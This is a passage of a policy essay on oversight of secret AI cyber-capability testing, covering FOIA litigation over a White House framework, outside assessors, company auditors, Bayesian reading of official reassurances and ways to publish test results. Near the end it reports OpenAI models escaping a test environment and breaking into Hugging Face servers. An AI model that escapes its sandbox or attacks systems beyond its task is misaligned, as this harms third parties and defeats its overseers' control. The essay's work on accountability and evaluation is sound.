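The panel also depended on the regulator for information. In January 2005, six months after finishing the classified report, the panel was still asking for details of security measures at reactors. The regulator then supplied them, but the panel couldn't have forced it to. A panel reviewing an AI test would be in the same position if the NSA gave it the scores but not the logs.

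The National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006) names the panel's members and its 15 outside reviewers, so readers could at least judge who had done the work. The reviewers included Richard Meserve, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Frank von Hippel, a physicist who had publicly warned about fires in spent fuel pools. Neither had to endorse the conclusions, but between them they would probably have caught a weak argument on either side. There is no public list of the people who reviewed the NSA's benchmark, if anyone outside the government did.

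The spent fuel study probably came out so much sooner mainly because Congress had demanded a public version from the start. The regulator could dispute the wording but could not easily withhold the whole report. Homeland Security had no such instruction for the grid study. The spent fuel study also had a separate public text, while the grid study was a single report that its sponsor could classify as a whole.

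Even nine months is too long for a review of AI test scores. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, a rate at which it would nearly quadruple in nine months (2^(9/4.7) ≈ 3.8). Congress would need to set a deadline of weeks for reviewing scores. A panel that took longer could still usefully report on whether the tests were well designed, because a test may stay in use through several generations of models.

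### What Trump's order leaves out

Executive Order 14409 doesn't require anyone to report to the public on the NSA's benchmark. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that it also requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the GAO no role. She is right about the text, but the order can't take away Congress's existing powers. The intelligence committees can still demand briefings, and a committee can still ask the GAO for an audit. Because the order requires none of this, someone in Congress has to request it and know enough to ask the right questions.

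The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which predate the order, didn't provide for public transparency about tests either. CAISI had published its assessments by choice, so officials could tell it to stop without breaking any promise to the public.

Senator Ted Budd's letter of 26 June illustrates how little one member of Congress can do about this. He sent it to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. His *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the full letter, which makes a polite request but sets no deadline and demands no documents. It is unclear whether either man replied. CAISI later published a report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, but this barely answers Budd's request, because he had asked about frontier models generally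 and officials may have planned the report anyway.

Congress could attach a small reporting duty to a must-pass law, such as the annual defence bill. For example, the NSA could have to report, within 30 days of each decision, how many models it had tested since the previous decision, how many had passed the threshold, and whether the tests had included industrial equipment. Utilities could then learn whether anyone had tested the kind of attack they worry about, without the NSA revealing any task or method.

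### Research centres as outside checkers

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, Mingyan Liu proposes instead that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. She objects that the NSA director has authority both to set the standard for a covered model and to decide which models meet it, and that no outside party with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake.

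These centres do research for the government, but contractors run them. Liu names four that already work on AI and cybersecurity:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

Restrictions on outside work mean that they don't depend on AI developers for money, so they have no stake in a developer's result.

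An assessor could catch errors that the NSA has little reason to look for, such as a benchmark with too many tasks that reward stealth. The NSA could ignore the assessor's advice, but an inspector general or a committee could later find it in the files.

The proposal's weakness is that all four centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes such centres as dependent on federal support and in long-term relationships with their sponsoring agencies. Those relationships are supposed to help the centres give independent advice, and the centres often know their sponsors' problems well. But a centre that expects to work for the same agency for another 20 years may soften its criticism.

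The Energy Department's laboratories might be a better choice for industrial systems. Idaho and Pacific Northwest are also federally funded research centres, and they have control engineers and real equipment. Their main sponsor is a different department, but they aren't free of conflicts either, since some of the laboratories work closely with the developers whose models they would be judging.

Liu acknowledges that adding an assessor would take time and money, but considers both manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. Liu seems right about the money. If ten specialists cost $400,000 each per year, including overheads, the total would be $4 million a year, which is a lot compared with CAISI's $10 million budget but very little for the Defense Department.

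Time could be a bigger problem. A centre that reviewed the benchmark once or twice a year would not delay any model's release. If it had to check every model's result and each check took ten days, each would use up a third of the 30 days the government can have. The government could avoid most of this delay by having the centre review the benchmark in advance and only spot-check individual results.

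### Company auditors and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and an independent board committee. The controls should cover cybersecurity risks and stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways.

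Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have until 31 January to set minimum internal standards for their controls, so an auditor hired on time may have to wait a month for the standards it will audit against.

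Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the deal has a "giant loophole". Her firm sells this kind of audit, so she has a commercial interest in the rules, but her question about who audits the auditors is fair. The companies hire the auditors, who report to the board committee under the Accord. A good audit might therefore improve a company's controls without giving the public any information.

The auditors probably won't see classified results either. Nothing in the reported terms of the Accord gives them access, and being hired by a developer doesn't give them a security clearance. An auditor with a clearance would still need the government to agree that they needed to know the score. Some of the developer's own staff may not know it for the same reason. An auditor might conclude that a company's cyber safeguards worked well without learning that the model had exceeded the NSA's threshold.

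This gap would be fairly easy to close. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies. He could arrange for one or two people at each audit firm to get clearances and see the results for the model they are auditing, though there is no public sign that he plans to.

Two weeks before the Accord, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders, arguing that audits should be mandatory as well as independent because companies decide what to disclose under voluntary transparency. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would have required independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as an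 attempt to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state laws.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the three main proposals as of early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law, but each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could run its own evaluations and block dangerous models. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive, while MONITOR goes furthest towards licensing because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

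Any of the three would improve on the Accord by giving the examiner legal powers over the companies. None would automatically give the examiner access to the NSA's files. But a regulator with the legal power to obtain models could use them to run its own attacks on a replica substation, with help from the national laboratories, and compare its scores with the NSA's. If the NSA had passed a model that opened the breaker in 15 of the regulator's 20 attempts, staff with security clearances at both agencies would have good reason to investigate why the results differed.

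## What people without a clearance can learn and infer

Anyone can ask for records of a secret programme under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Protect Democracy requested the White House's framework for testing AI models before release, and sued when the agencies didn't produce it. By December 2026 the government had released 132 almost blank pages and a list of the documents it was withholding. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on official statements and whatever results testers choose to publish.

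### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August 2026, four days after an official told reporters that the framework was complete, Protect Democracy sent the same request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce bureau that handles export controls. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asks for the framework's full text and the terms on which companies take part in Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. It also asks who participates in each programme and what legal authority each programme has.

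The request doesn't cover test results. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says the group isn't seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. This was probably sensible, because judges rarely order agencies to release classified material, but it means a utility might not learn whether the NSA has tested a model on industrial equipment, even if the group wins everything it asked for.

The agencies had ten days to decide whether to speed up the request. El-Mallawany (2026), one of the group's lawyers, describes their replies, with dates, in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*. On the tenth day, the cyber director's office said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office said it couldn't accept requests as attachments and asked her to paste the text into an email. By 1 September, neither the Treasury nor the Commerce bureau had acknowledged the request.

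The complaint about resources is believable. The Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) reported a backlog of 144 requests for the third quarter of the fiscal year, during which it processed 110. Other agencies are slow too. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, the government's backlog reached a record in fiscal 2025, and the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request. At the pace of progress that AISI estimated in February, the length of tasks that AI can complete would more than double in that time, so a test score released that slowly would be mainly of historical interest.

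Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. In its motion for a preliminary injunction, it asked the court to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and hand over the records by the end of the month (Protect Democracy, 2026). It also asked for a Vaughn index, a list that describes each document an agency withholds and gives the legal reason.

The science office released 132 pages about two weeks later. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, they were almost entirely redacted and disclosed little beyond the involvement of two officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer.

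On 15 September the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, Gold Eagle's terms as given to AI companies, documents identifying the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. The cyber director's office replied by letter on 30 October on behalf of all four bodies. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and its index.

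| Record | Pages | Date | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the administration refused despite an agreement in September. That agreement may have covered only the timetable, since El-Mallawany had told Marcus she expected to settle a "production schedule".

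No court appears to have ruled on the exemptions by early December.

### Whether the exemptions fit

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. The letter says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". But in August, the official who wouldn't describe the framework to Axios had implied that it was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. The rules allow information to be classified even after a FOIA request, under closer supervision than usual. If the framework was already classified when the White House went over it with AI companies, the company staff who saw it should have had clearances.

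The claim is also a little odd for the 28 messages, 27 of them emails, because officials aren't supposed to send classified information by ordinary email. They may have used a secure system. They could also argue that each name is harmless alone, but that a foreign intelligence service could learn from the full list where to find the strongest unreleased models.

For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which mainly protects what companies tell the government about threats. According to the index, officials took the trusted partners' names from confidential customer lists that developers submitted, so the Act might cover those names if the lists count as threat information. The Act seems less likely to cover a framework that the government wrote itself. Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, fits the customer lists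 much better.

Exemption 5 covers privileged communications. The government cites the privileges for the president's communications, lawyers' advice and internal deliberation. These fit the draft order well, because it was a draft and included discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. At least the deliberation privilege fits the framework poorly, because it protects advice given before a decision rather than a policy the government has adopted. Showing the framework's text to companies also weakens the claim that it is an internal document.

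A judge could read the seven pages in private and decide whether any part can be released. The letter says no part can reasonably be separated out for release. That would be surprising for a document meant to set out confidentiality, security and intellectual property terms, even if one paragraph contained the classified threshold. But judges usually defer to agencies on national security, so Protect Democracy could lose even if it has the better argument about most of the document.

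The earliest message in the index that names trusted partners is dated 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were choosing who could use particular models before they had finished writing the rules. The index also lists no document described as Gold Eagle's terms of participation. The search may have missed them, or companies may have joined without written terms, so a waterworks deciding whether to report a flaw to Gold Eagle has good reason to ask for written terms.

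### How much a reassurance is worth

If an agency announces that a new model can't attack operational technology (OT) without a human expert to guide it, but gives no figures, an outsider can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to change their mind. They would need to estimate how likely the claim was to be true before the announcement, how likely the agency would be to make the announcement if the claim were true, and how likely it would be to make it if the claim were false.

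Before the announcement, he thinks there is a 30% chance that the model can attack OT (his prior). He expects the agency to issue such a reassurance 90% of the time when a model can't, and 40% of the time when it can.

Imagine 1,000 models like this one. Of the 300 that can attack OT, the agency reassures the public about 120. Of the 700 that can't, it reassures the public about 630. That makes 750 reassurances, of which 120 are false, so the chance that a reassured model is dangerous is 120 ÷ 750, or 16%. As a formula:

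P(can attack | reassurance) = (0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.16

The announcement has roughly halved his estimate. If better checking cut false reassurances from 40% to 10%, only 30 of the 300 dangerous models would receive one, and his estimate would be 30 ÷ 660, or about 5%.

The prior depends on public evidence and on the specific capability claimed. Given Booz Allen's experiments and AISI's results, a 30% prior is probably too low for the best models of late 2026 if the claim is about attacking a small plant whose network nobody monitors. It might be reasonable for a well-defended substation. An announcement that omits the type of target is hard to use.

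| Prior | Reassurances when the model can attack | Chance that it can, after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 16% |
| 30% | 10% | 5% |
| 80% | 40% | 64% |
| 80% | 10% | 31% |
| 30% | 90% | 30% |

The last row describes an agency that reassures the public equally often whatever it finds, so its statements are not evidence of what it found, even though most of them are true.

The 40% combines two kinds of failure. Perhaps the tests miss 100 of the 300 dangerous models, because of a weak scaffold or too few attempts, and the agency sincerely reassures the public about 90 of those. The tests catch the other 200, but officials still reassure the public about 30 of them, say because they want to use the capability themselves. An inspector who compared every announcement with the logs could prevent those 30 false reassurances, which would lower the risk from 16% to 12.5%. Perfect tests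 with no inspector would lower it to about 7%. With these numbers, improving the tests lowers the risk more than making officials more honest, but getting down to 5% requires some of both.

An accurate report can easily give false reassurance, even when nobody means to mislead. Around the start of May 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that no model had completed AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower. This was true, but GPT-5.5, like Mythos Preview before it, had failed in the range's office network, not at its control system. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* dates AISI's announcement of the first success to 13 May. A utility that took the earlier failures as reassurance about its own controllers would have been relying on evidence that had little to do with them.

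The 90% matters more when the agency says nothing. In the example, it stays silent about 180 of the 300 dangerous models and only 70 of the 700 harmless ones, so silence would raise the estimate from 30% to 72%. That inference works only for an agency that usually reports good news. The NSA publishes no scores for any model, so its silence about a particular one is almost no evidence either way. AISI is in between, because it usually publishes but has several innocent reasons for not having reported on Cooling Tower since May.

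A developer's admission that its model is dangerous is fairly strong evidence if making it would lose the developer sales, and weaker evidence if the developer gains customers or attention by having the most powerful model.

### Publishing results without exposing equipment

An agency could make its statements much more informative without describing anyone's plant.

The government could publish its testing methods and keep the targets secret. For an attack on a pump, it would disclose what tools the model had, where in the network it started, how much computation it could use and whether its safeguards were on. Outside experts could then spot a test that was too easy or too hard. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, proposes that CAISI, which he helped to establish, also publish a public tier of evaluations alongside the classified ones. Federal buyers could then require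 evidence from those evaluations, including which limits a product had been checked against and how uncertain the results were. He would start with biodefence, child safety and tracing the origin of synthetic material, so evaluations of industrial systems would come later.

The usual objection to publishing details of the tests is that it shows attackers what to evade. Taylor replies that the encryption protecting federal systems uses public algorithms, and that people trust the new post-quantum standards because NIST developed them in the open. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a good cipher stays secure as long as its key is secret, while a test gets worse if developers can train on its tasks. His argument is therefore stronger for publishing how the agency runs and scores its tests than for publishing the tasks.

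Success rates with run counts are easier to produce, because the agency has to count the runs anyway. A reader who sees "three of ten" can work out the uncertainty for himself, which he can't do with "limited success". Partial progress is also worth reporting, because defenders can get early warning from a series of averages before any model finishes. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, its office network range, while the next best model averaged 16. AISI also says how many runs each curve is based on, so a reader can see, for example, that the high-computation results for one older model come from only five runs.

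A success rate alone doesn't show how hard the target was. Three successes in ten would be alarming against a well-run power company but ordinary against a plant with default passwords. An agency under pressure could choose an easy or hard test range to get the figure it wanted, so a rate should come with at least a short description of the method.

The agency could deal with some of this by building a public twin of its secret range, with the same general structure but invented equipment and different flaws. Anyone could run models on the twin. Suppose five models succeed in 0, 1, 3, 6 and 9 of ten attempts on the secret range and in 0, 2, 3, 5 and 10 on the twin. The agency could announce that the two ranges rank models in the same order, and utilities could use the public scores as a rough guide to the secret ones.

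Developers would eventually train on the twin, perhaps by accident. If a new model then succeeded in nine of ten attempts on the twin but two of ten on the secret range, only people with clearances would see the gap. The agency would have to compare the two ranges regularly and say when the twin had stopped being useful. A twin also takes a lot of work to build. AISI needed five months for a single office network. A twin might still be the best option for water systems, because thousands of small utilities have similar problems and can't pay for their own tests.

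Sealed predictions would reveal nothing at first. The agency would write down its prediction, such as "this model will open the breaker in fewer than two of ten attempts", and run the file through a hash function. This produces a short string of characters that can't be turned back into the text and would change if anyone altered the file. The agency would publish the string immediately and the file a year later, and anyone could check that the two match. The file must also include a long random number. Otherwise, an outsider who guessed the wording could try every score from zero to ten until one produced the published string.

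This would stop officials from rewriting their conclusions after an attack. Over time it would also measure how often an agency's reassurances are false, which was a guess in the Bayesian example. If the agency opened 20 sealed reassurances and later public tests proved three of them wrong, the rate would be about 15%, though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 38%. An agency could cheat by sealing contradictory predictions and opening only those that proved correct, so it would need to number them and commit to opening all of them on fixed dates. The method would not help an operator who has to decide this month whether to buy monitoring. No government appears to use it for AI tests.

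A second government can repeat the test without either government revealing its targets. If another agency with the same error rates independently reached the same reassuring conclusion, the 16% in the example would fall to about 8%. But if the second agency used the first one's scaffold, it would probably miss the same dangerous models, and the figure would stay close to 16%. If both governments announce the result of a single test, the second announcement adds no evidence. CAISI and AISI have already assessed a Chinese model together. A joint report helps catch mistakes in the analysis, but separate tests followed by a comparison would be better evidence.

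Repeating a test also requires access to the model. A second government can download an open-weight model at any time, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed one. Anthropic's reported decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI suggests that a government can't count on that cooperation. Agencies in allied countries that share intelligence may also have the same reasons not to disclose their results.

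Success rates with a short description of the method are the most useful starting point for a utility. Agencies could add them to reports they already write, and operators could act on them immediately. Sealed predictions make more sense for the NSA, because it is unlikely to publish its scores soon and the predictions could let others judge its record later.

### What developers' own reports add

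Developers usually publish a long safety report, often called a system card, with a major new model. These reports can discuss hacking at length and still be little help to a plant operator. The main finding of *Section 3*, a summary of the seven pages on cyber risk in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, is that the model outgrew nearly all existing cyber benchmarks and could find and exploit unknown software flaws with little human help. Anthropic responded by limiting access to vetted partners and monitoring use with classifiers. A water company can infer from the finding that its software suppliers should look for flaws quickly, but the finding doesn't include a success rate for attacks on industrial controllers.

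The public figures for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on Cooling Tower come from AISI. Anthropic's account of the water plant experiment at Pacific Northwest is more specific about industrial equipment than most developers' writing, but it omits the number of runs.

Developers can publish far more when they have to. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups OpenAI had invited, published their own analysis the same day. The two groups worked from about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack. Protect Democracy contrasts this response with the government's secrecy.

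The comparison is somewhat too favourable to OpenAI. Taylor notes that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in five days before OpenAI realised one of its own tests was the source, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident quiet. But the arrangement would suit OT tests well. A developer could let an outside group read the logs of its model's attacks on a replica plant and publish how many runs there were, where each one stopped and how often a person helped, while the logs stayed private. The developer wouldn't need the government's permission unless the test used classified or otherwise protected information, and a developer with its own testbed could avoid using either.
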